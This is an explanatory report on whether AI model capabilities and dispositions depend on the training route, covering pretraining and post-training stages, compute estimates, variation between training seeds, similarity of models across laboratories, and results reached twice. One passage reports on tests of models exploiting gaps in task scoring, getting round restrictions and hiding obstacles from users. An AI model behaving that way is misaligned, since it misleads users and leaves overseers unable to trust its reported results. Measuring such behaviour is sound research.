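# Whether AI Capabilities Depend on the Training Route, and What That Means for Monitoring Training Runs

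## What is a training route, and why ask whether it fixes the outcome?

A training route is the procedure that produces an AI model: the data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the order of the stages, the training methods and the amount of computation. The companies that build the most capable models follow different routes and keep most of the details secret, yet their models often score within a few points of one another on the same tests. This may be because almost any competent procedure of a given size produces the same abilities. It may also be because the companies copy each other, in which case a larger change of procedure would produce a different kind of model.

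Most of the models discussed here are language models, which are neural networks that take in text and assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The network's computation depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

### How developers make a model

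Few developers publish their full training procedure. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the full procedure for a family of six open models. The largest, with about 375 billion parameters, is a good example.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model with untrained parameters learns to predict the next token, in this case on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific writing and material in many languages. This stage uses most of the computation and provides most of the model's knowledge. The result is a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

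The K2 Team then ran mid-training, which continued the same prediction task on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, with longer documents, more worked reasoning and records of software agents carrying out tasks. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that training for frontier models now generally includes such a stage. Mid-training can determine whether later stages work at all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same reinforcement-learning recipe greatly improved reasoning in Qwen, a model family from Alibaba, but failed on Meta's Llama. It attributes the difference to Qwen's mid-training having been dense in reasoning, while Llama's was not.

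Everything after this point is post-training, which has two main methods. In fine-tuning, developers show the model chosen examples, such as a question with a good answer. The objective hardly changes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes it as still maximising the probability of the next token, but counting only the tokens of the answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. RL therefore has little to reinforce when the model never succeeds at a task.

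For their largest model, the K2 Team trained five separate RL versions, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. They merged the five by combining their parameters, which took a few minutes, and then fine-tuned the result to address the remaining gaps. The smaller models needed different training. For two of them, the coding version performed better when it started from a checkpoint already trained on mathematics. In the smallest model, RL on mathematics sharply reduced the variety of the outputs, so the team had to alternate it with coding. The order of fine-tuning and RL can also vary. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, went through fine-tuning, RL, fine-tuning on the best outputs of that RL, and then RL again.

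Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In the simplest version, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a richer version, in which the student writes the text, the teacher gives its probabilities for the tokens, and the student adjusts toward those probabilities with no outside reward. The K2 Team used this method with several teachers to finish training their smallest model, at the stage where the larger models received fine-tuning.

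Performance can still rise after training ends, because it also depends on inference compute, the computation used to run the model. A model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts, with a checker picking the best. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, notes that a single request needs far less computation than a training run, although the total over all users can exceed training by several orders of magnitude. The claim that a model can do a task is therefore incomplete without the amount of computation available to the model.

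Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, offers a simplified picture of training in which pretraining creates latent abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and RL then elicit them, or bring them out. He grants that newer methods blur the line between the phases. The picture is useful, but it is also a hypothesis about training routes. If it holds, post-training methods should be largely interchangeable, since they all elicit the same latent abilities. If RL can build abilities that the base model lacked, the choice of method matters more.

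### Loss, perplexity and compute

Pretraining loss is the average error of a base model's predictions on held-out text, meaning text that was not in the training data:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, a token given one half adds 0.69, and a token given one in a hundred adds 4.6. Perplexity is e to the power L, so the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity. A model that always divided its probability equally among k tokens, including the one that came next, would have a perplexity of k.

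In November 2026, OpenAI published log-perplexities for its own models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began to produce new results in mathematics about 0.76. Taken as natural logarithms, these correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The numbers are low partly because the test text is OpenAI's own code, and code is easier to predict than prose. Using another text, or tokenizing the same text differently, would change the numbers, so log-perplexities from different companies can't be compared directly. Log-perplexity also has a floor, because no text is perfectly predictable, and nobody knows how low that floor is.

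Loss describes a model partway along its training route. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the RL stage. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

The other common yardstick is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. For pretraining a simple rule gives a good estimate:

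training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens thus needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. The example would occupy some 33,000 such chips for a week, and more in practice, because chips rarely reach that speed. (FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works, is a different quantity and easy to confuse with the total.)

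Many current models use only part of the network for each token, so only the active parameters count. The largest K2-Horizon model activates about 23.6 billion of its 375 billion parameters. By the rule, its pretraining took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, half as much as the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family, which uses all its parameters for every token and was trained on more text.

The rule leaves out post-training, failed and experimental runs, and the computation used for a teacher model or for machine-written training text. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining alone because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent, and at most about 14 percent in the large cases they knew of. Those figures are from 2024, and reinforcement learning has since taken on a much larger role, so leaving out post-training is now harder to defend.

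### What might depend on the route

Capabilities are the outcome people usually have in mind. A capability is a task a model can do when competently prompted and equipped, so it reflects the model's best performance rather than its average.

No single test covers everything, so researchers often use a combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computes it from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which is similar to how examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how fast the score rises from there. On the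 puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, the expected score is 25 percent at an ECI of 140 and 72 percent at 150. A statistical procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from published results, using the overlap between the tests that different models took to place them on one scale. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four usable benchmark scores to get a rating. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.

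The index suits comparisons between routes because it uses only test results, with no information about compute, data or developer. But it reduces ability to one number. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Two models with equal scores may therefore have different strengths because of how they were trained. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, which inflates the score.

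Dispositions are what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do, and developers test for them separately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists checks on whether models get round explicit restrictions, hide obstacles from users or take destructive actions. OpenAI also tracks warning signs of such behaviour from step to step during RL. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often current models exploit a gap in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. The rates ran from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News in *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Disposition alone does not explain this difference, since a model that cannot do a task honestly may have no other way to score well, but few people would guess so wide a spread from ability scores.

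A network's internal structure is how it arrives at its outputs, including which features of a text it represents and the steps by which it uses them. Two networks can behave identically but differ internally. Shuffling the neurons within a layer and moving their connections with them changes the position of nearly every parameter, but this difference is trivial because the network still computes exactly the same function. The difference is more serious when two networks reach the same answers by different methods, as two programs may sort a list by different algorithms. These networks will agree on every test that both pass, but may give different answers on an unfamiliar input.

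### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Two runs of the same training recipe may give different results, because each run's starting parameters and data order are randomized using a number called the seed. Path dependence is the degree to which the outcome varies with such details.

A recipe could give the same result every time and still produce abilities that no other recipe does, so repeated runs of one recipe cannot show whether different recipes reach the same abilities. Comparisons between companies can show this only in part, because companies change many things at once and borrow from one another. Cleaner comparisons hold most things fixed. For example, the K2 Team trained two models on the same 22 trillion tokens. One uses all of its 32 billion parameters on every token, and the other activates fewer than 5 billion. The second matched the first or came within a few points on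 every benchmark.

Routes also differ in how much compute they need. By the rule above, the sparser of those two models needed about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for pretraining and the other 4 × 10^24, roughly seven times as much for nearly the same ability. A difference in the opposite direction would matter just as much, because most developers could not use a route that needed a hundred times more compute. Distillation takes little compute for the student only because somebody else has trained the teacher. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not build on American progress, through distillation and other means.

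The answers need not be the same for every outcome. Capabilities could converge across recipes while dispositions scatter even between repeated runs.

This question matters to regulators because many rules target one part of the route. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that AI laws in the major jurisdictions are largely based on the assumption that more pretraining is the way to more capability, and some use a training compute threshold as their trigger. Companies have also begun to restrain single stages. UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks while smaller-scale research continued. Limiting one stage slows the growth of capabilities only to the extent that other routes work less well or cost more. And if dispositions depend on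 the route more than capabilities do, an inspector who knows exactly what a model can do will still need to know how its developer trained it.

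## If the same recipe is run twice, do the same capabilities appear?

People who disagree about this tend to have one of two pictures of training in mind. In the high path-dependence picture, what a network learns early determines what it can learn later. Suppose feature A makes feature C easy to learn, feature B makes feature D easy to learn, and C and D serve the same function, so a network with one of them gains nothing from the other. If chance puts A slightly ahead of B, the network learns C rather than D. In the low path-dependence picture, the network learns both A and B whatever the order, or a more efficient mechanism replaces the earlier ones late in training, so the chance difference doesn't affect the final network.

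If path dependence is high, a test halfway through a run would be a good guide to the finished model, and early corrections would last. But two companies following nearly the same recipe could end up with different models. If path dependence is low, the companies' models would be alike, but a late reorganisation of the model could remove whatever an inspector had seen earlier.

People disagree partly because they define path dependence differently. Almost every random seed might lead to the same result, while a deliberate nudge early in training, too specific to happen by chance, leads to a different one. Some people would call that process path-dependent and others would not. Repeated runs would miss the effect of such a nudge because they measure only the variation that chance produces. Most of the evidence fits an intermediate view, that path dependence is low for loss and moderate to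 high for particular representations and behaviours.

### How two copies of a network come apart

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied how small a difference between two training runs can be and still matter. They trained a small image classifier to a chosen point, made two copies, and added a little noise to one copy's parameters. They then trained both copies on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness fixed, so any difference at the end came from the noise.

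They measured the difference in four ways. One was the distance between the two sets of parameters. Another was the loss barrier, which tests whether blends of the two networks still work:

barrier = max over α of [ loss(αθ + (1−α)θ′) − α·loss(θ) − (1−α)·loss(θ′) ]

Here θ and θ′ are the two sets of parameters, and α runs from 0 to 1. If every blend works about as well as the originals, the barrier is near zero and the networks are versions of the same solution. The researchers also calculated the barrier after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's, and compared the two networks' internal representations of the same images.

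At the very start of training, changing a single parameter was enough to produce a large barrier between the copies. The same change had much less effect when made just 0.5 percent of the way through, and by the halfway point only very large changes had any effect. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers, so the copies probably differed in more than the order of their neurons, although a better matching method might find a correspondence. The copies still reached similar accuracy. The experiment provides evidence about the solutions that training finds, but little about whether one copy could do something the other could not.

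Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable during fine-tuning, but that longer pretraining did not always add stability. On two of five language tasks, the checkpoint of BERT, an early language model from Google, with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also made OLMo, a more modern language model, less stable when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues roughly the opposite, that longer pretraining brings more stability. Its main evidence is that fine-tuned copies of BERT often have barriers between them, while copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, do not.

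### Different parameters, similar predictions

Training runs look much more alike when their models are compared by their predictions. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, size, optimisation method, data augmentation and seed. They saved each one about 70 times during training, which gave about 150,000 models. They described each model by the probabilities it gave to ten classes for each of 50,000 images, which makes it a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions.

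Three dimensions captured 76 percent of the structure in the distances between the models, even though the models could have scattered anywhere in that space. Architecture affected a network's path the most, while the random seed had very little effect. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of similar design but moved along it faster.

This is compatible with the butterfly effect, since very different parameters can produce similar predictions. Some of the agreement also comes from training every network on the same labels. On test images, the three dimensions captured 63 percent, and architectures differed more. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) argues from simpler linear models that the path is narrow because the task is narrow, and that the networks could follow other paths. If so, tasks with several good solutions could still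 produce several kinds of network.

Grokking offers a different test because it greatly changes the course of learning. A network that groks memorises its training examples first and generalises only long afterwards. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) produced both grokking and ordinary steady learning from the same data and architecture by changing only the scale of the starting parameters. One task was to tell ordered from disordered states in a simple model of a magnet, and the other was addition on a clock with 113 hours. Both routes led to the same features, which were the magnet's energy in the first task and sine and cosine waves in the second, but the networks encoded them differently. In the addition task, the researchers could remove far more parameters from some steadily trained networks than from the grokked ones before they stopped working.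 These are tiny networks on tasks with well-understood solutions, so the results show that very different routes can lead to the same features, but not how often they do in a language model.

### Repeated runs of language models

Average results for language models usually vary little between runs of the same recipe. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that loss had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across five runs of a 300-million-parameter model, which is less than 1 percent in perplexity. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares fifty pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with different starting parameters and data orders. Accuracy was generally consistent within each size. The only two outliers were at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training.

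Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, repeated a much larger run. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing nothing but the starting parameters. The spread at the end depended heavily on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score (%) | Standard deviation across runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
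| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 |
| GSM8k (word problems in mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.52 |

Small tests gave noisier results. The spreads for programming and mathematics were also large relative to the scores, because the models could barely do these tasks. For example, a spread of 1.75 points around a mean of 11.9 is about 15 percent of the score. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports wider variation across eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied substantially between seeds, while HellaSwag and perplexity stayed fairly steady.

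Two runs can get the same score on a test while giving different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On a four-choice test where each model spreads its answers evenly, that means giving the same answer to about 62 percent of the questions. The runs also varied widely on tests of gender bias, which is closer to a disposition than a capability, but the researchers attributed this variation to unreliable tests.

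Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured disagreement between runs throughout training by comparing the probabilities they gave to the next token, using five of the ten runs at each model size. The runs started out alike because all were guessing, and became more alike by about step 256, when they had learned how common each word is. Then they began to use context, and until about step 2,000 they moved sharply apart, even though loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly came back together, while the smallest hardly did. The runs agreed most on common words, and on rare words they finished further apart than they had started.

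Models that score about the same on a standard test can perform very differently on unfamiliar cases. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the examples and the starting parameters of a small added layer. On new examples of the familiar kind, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the words are the same but the second sentence does not follow, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent. Some copies relied on shared words, a shortcut that rarely gave wrong answers on the training data. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that loss barriers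 separated the copies using the shortcut from those that generalised better. In this case, at least, the kind of divergence that the butterfly experiments measured accompanied a difference in ability.

### Skills that appear in some runs only

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated training runs enough times to see how the results were distributed. For one task, they trained 200 small networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At the smallest sizes, every network failed. At larger sizes, some networks mostly failed and others mostly succeeded, with few in between. As size increased further, the share that succeeded rose gradually.

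They found a similar split in real language models from the Qwen2.5 family. Repeating all of pretraining would have cost too much, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training with 80 random seeds on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 percent of the mix, some runs of the 500-million-parameter model scored near 0 percent and others scored 25 percent or more. Guessing scores 25 percent, so most of this difference came from whether a run learned to answer in the required format. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format in every run.

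The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the split does not appear to be an illusion caused by all-or-nothing scoring, which is how sceptics have explained sudden jumps in ability. The distribution of pretraining loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, so loss did not reveal the split.

Suppose each run of a recipe has a 30 percent chance of producing a skill, and that models score 80 percent with the skill and 20 percent without it. The mean score is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38 percent, which no single run would obtain. A developer who trains once has a 70 percent chance of not seeing the skill, and may conclude that the recipe does not teach it. The developer would need nine runs for at least a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. If the developer compares two equally good recipes by running each once, there is a 42 percent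 chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) that one will appear to be 60 points better. Now suppose a larger model has a 70 percent chance of learning the skill. The mean rises from 38 to 62 percent, but the most common score rises from 20 to 80 percent. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 49 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7) of seeing that 60-point increase, and could mistake it for a sudden breakthrough.

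Timing also varies between runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested when each of the ten-seed models from *PolyPythias* learned to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never did. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned it abruptly, but at different points in training. The change coincided with the network learning which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump, most of the skill appeared there too, so a model that lacks a skill may need only a small change to gain it.

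### Judging a recipe from one run

Developers seldom repeat an expensive run, and the mistakes in the invented example also happen in practice. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model whose error rate seemed to fall from 4.9 to 3.5 percent as the training set grew. With three new seeds, the average error rate was about 4 percent at every training set size. Large effects on an average score are more reliable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a warm-up stage of training on artificial symbol sequences. This stage raised the average score by 1.7 to 1.9 points with each of three seeds, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9.

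The error bars that developers usually publish reflect only the limited number of test questions, so they don't show how much scores vary between seeds. In the ten 7-billion-parameter runs, the variation between seeds was generally smaller than those error bars, but in the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), it was about twice the sampling error.

A single training run can be enough to estimate roughly how noisy a benchmark is. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting parameters in half of them and the data order in the other half. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last few checkpoints of a single run. But if scores on a skill fall into a high group and a low group across runs, one run can't reveal that it landed in the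 low group, because all its late checkpoints would be in that group.

### From small models to the frontier

The ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained appear to be the largest published set of repeated pretraining runs. Each took about 9 × 10^21 FLOP by the rule of six, and the largest K2-Horizon model took about 240 times as much. Claims about repeated runs at the frontier are therefore extrapolations from much smaller runs.

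Most of the trends are reassuring. Larger models agreed with each other more, learned skills earlier and less often failed to learn them, so a skill that small models learn by luck is probably close to certain to appear in a frontier model. These trends are weaker evidence about skills at the limit of what a frontier model can learn. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, runs divided into two groups around the limit of what their models could learn.

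Larger models sometimes vary more between runs than smaller ones. In one grammar experiment, all the three-layer networks scored around 70 percent, while most six-layer networks scored 100 percent and a few scored 0, because the larger networks could apply a rule systematically and some learned the wrong one. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that when two sizes of BERT were each fine-tuned 1,000 times, the larger model's error rate varied almost three times as much as the smaller one's.

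Nearly all of this evidence concerns pretraining and fine-tuning, where the training text is the same whatever the model does. Reinforcement learning could well be less repeatable, since a model that happens to find a strategy early will practice it more, and one that misses it may never practice it.

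## Do models from different laboratories come out alike, and why?

Comparing models from different companies tests more than the luck of one recipe, because each company chose its own data and methods. By overall score, the best of these models are close together. Epoch AI publishes scores on its Capabilities Index with confidence intervals. At the end of 2025 the leading models of seven developers stood as follows:

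| Developer | Model | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 149.0 to 157.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 146.6 to 152.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 144.6 to 150.0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | 145.3 | 139.5 to 152.5 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.1 | 142.5 to 146.9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 144.7 | 141.8 to 147.6 |

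The top three models' intervals overlap. All seven models score within ten points of each other, about a third of the gap between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 (125.8) and Gemini 3 Pro. Ho and colleagues used a different scale and found their ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other, while the frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year. That puts the tenth model roughly four months behind the first.

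### One factor in the scores

Benchmarks mostly agree about which model is best. They would disagree if each company's training route produced its own mixture of skills, even if the models' total scores were equal. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 means that two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for two tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories, so a coding test predicts the ranking on a mathematics test almost as well as on another coding test.

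A single number per model also predicts the scores themselves fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted their index to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index explained, on average, 71 percent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81 percent on those with more than 40.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for differences between models that general capability doesn't explain. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that captures the most variation between models, then the next such sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance, and the benchmarks that dominate it all have positive and fairly similar weights. The second was only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models score high on it if they are good at operating a computer or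 doing simulated office work, and low if they are good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

(The half and the 71 to 81 percent are answers to different questions. The component analysis covers thinly tested benchmarks too, and fills in missing scores from similar models.)

These figures may overstate how alike current models are. Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks are inflated when the results span many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Shoe size and reading ability correlate among schoolchildren in the same way, because both increase with age. Filling in missing scores from similar models may strengthen the common pattern further. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that earlier analyses disagree even about the number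 of factors, with one from 2023 finding three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another from the same year finding one. The general factor describes several years of progress well, but it is less informative about the differences between this year's leading models.

It also has two interpretations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep version, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the contingent version, the abilities are separate and each takes separate work, but every company develops all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent version, because Anthropic concentrated on software agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.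 A better test would use a skill that no developer had trained for, but outsiders don't know what is in the training data.

### The same wrong answers

Two competent models agree on many questions because both are right. Shared wrong answers are better evidence of similarity, since there are usually several ways to be wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, the average was 60 percent, against 33 percent if models chose at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, it was 42 percent, against a chance rate of 13 percent.

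Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models agree when both are wrong. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while accuracy mattered much more. Their fitted equation predicts that two models from different companies will give the same wrong answer to 73.7 percent of the questions they both miss if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, and to 51.9 percent if each is one standard deviation less accurate. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company or a shared base architecture each added about 7 points, more than accuracy did.

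Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their answers were otherwise unrelated. If two models are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions, they should both be right on 64 percent and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), for an expected agreement of 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / 0.347, or about 0.42. The published measure uses the models' probabilities for each option instead of their final choices alone, so it does not treat two models that narrowly favor different options as disagreeing completely.

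Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy in every subject category of both benchmarks. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

Part of this pattern could come from the tests. Some wrong options tempt everybody, so models can easily agree more often than chance. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and Ho and colleagues note that some benchmarks have many. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 questions in 100, and two strong models both give the true answer to those 4. These answers are scored as four identical errors. If both models also get 6 other questions wrong and agree on 2 of them by luck, they agree on 6 of 10 shared errors, or 60 percent. A weaker pair that gives the same 4 true answers, but gets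 30 other questions wrong and agrees on 10 of them, agrees on 14 of 34, or 41 percent. Measured agreement would then rise with accuracy, although both pairs agree on one third of the real mistakes they share.

The models still differ in knowledge. Goel and colleagues trained larger models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on answers from smaller ones (1 to 3 billion). They looked at test questions that the small model got right and the large one got wrong even after fine-tuning on correct answers. The large models trained on the small models' answers got 42 percent of these right, so those answers contained knowledge the large models had lacked.

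Whatever its cause, the overlap can affect hiring and grading. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, only 0.75^20, or 0.3 percent, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit whom any sensible method would have rejected, but the gap is large. Similarity also distorts grading. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent correct, although the Llama model was more accurate.

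### Results reached twice

Multiple-choice tests provide little evidence about work at the limit of what models can do. Cases where two developers reach the same difficult result are more informative, provided the developers really worked independently.

At the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for secondary-school students, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Both models reasoned and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Harmonic's Aristotle also solved five problems, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover reached five after the contest deadline. These two systems wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

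The routes differed in how exact the training signal was, because a Lean proof either passes the checker or fails, while a proof in prose needs a judge. But the formal systems also began as language models with ordinary pretraining, so the two routes are independent only in their later stages. None of the four systems solved the sixth problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*, OpenAI's model gave "no answer" to this problem, the hardest one. The shared failure is weak evidence that the systems are alike, because nearly all the human contestants failed to solve it too.

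The second case is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on at most three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed δ above zero, no algorithm can solve the problem in fewer than 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted this by finding an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, with a computer-checked proof.

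OpenAI's model found its proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 16, and Lean confirmed it the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. OpenAI announced the proof on October 26. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that a few hours later Anthropic announced that its own model had reached a nearly identical proof, also on October 16. Both companies published their arguments in prose and in Lean, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that OpenAI's algorithm also counts the solutions, and that its Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the prose version but still refutes the hypothesis.

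The companies compete fiercely and train their models separately, but the two models were not fully independent. Both had learned from the same published literature on algorithms, which contained doubts about the hypothesis. Ryan Williams of MIT, a leading researcher in the field, had questioned the hypothesis publicly for years, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Both companies were also working through famous open problems at the time, and OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts on October 6.

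The shared date is odd. If each model had been equally likely to succeed on any day of a two-month period, the chance of a match would have been 1 in 60. But people notice coincidences after the fact, and that autumn produced many results among which one could occur. The near-identical argument is more significant. The problem may have one fairly short route to a solution, which any strong enough model finds, or a hint may have passed from one company to the other. Outsiders can't tell which without the companies' logs.

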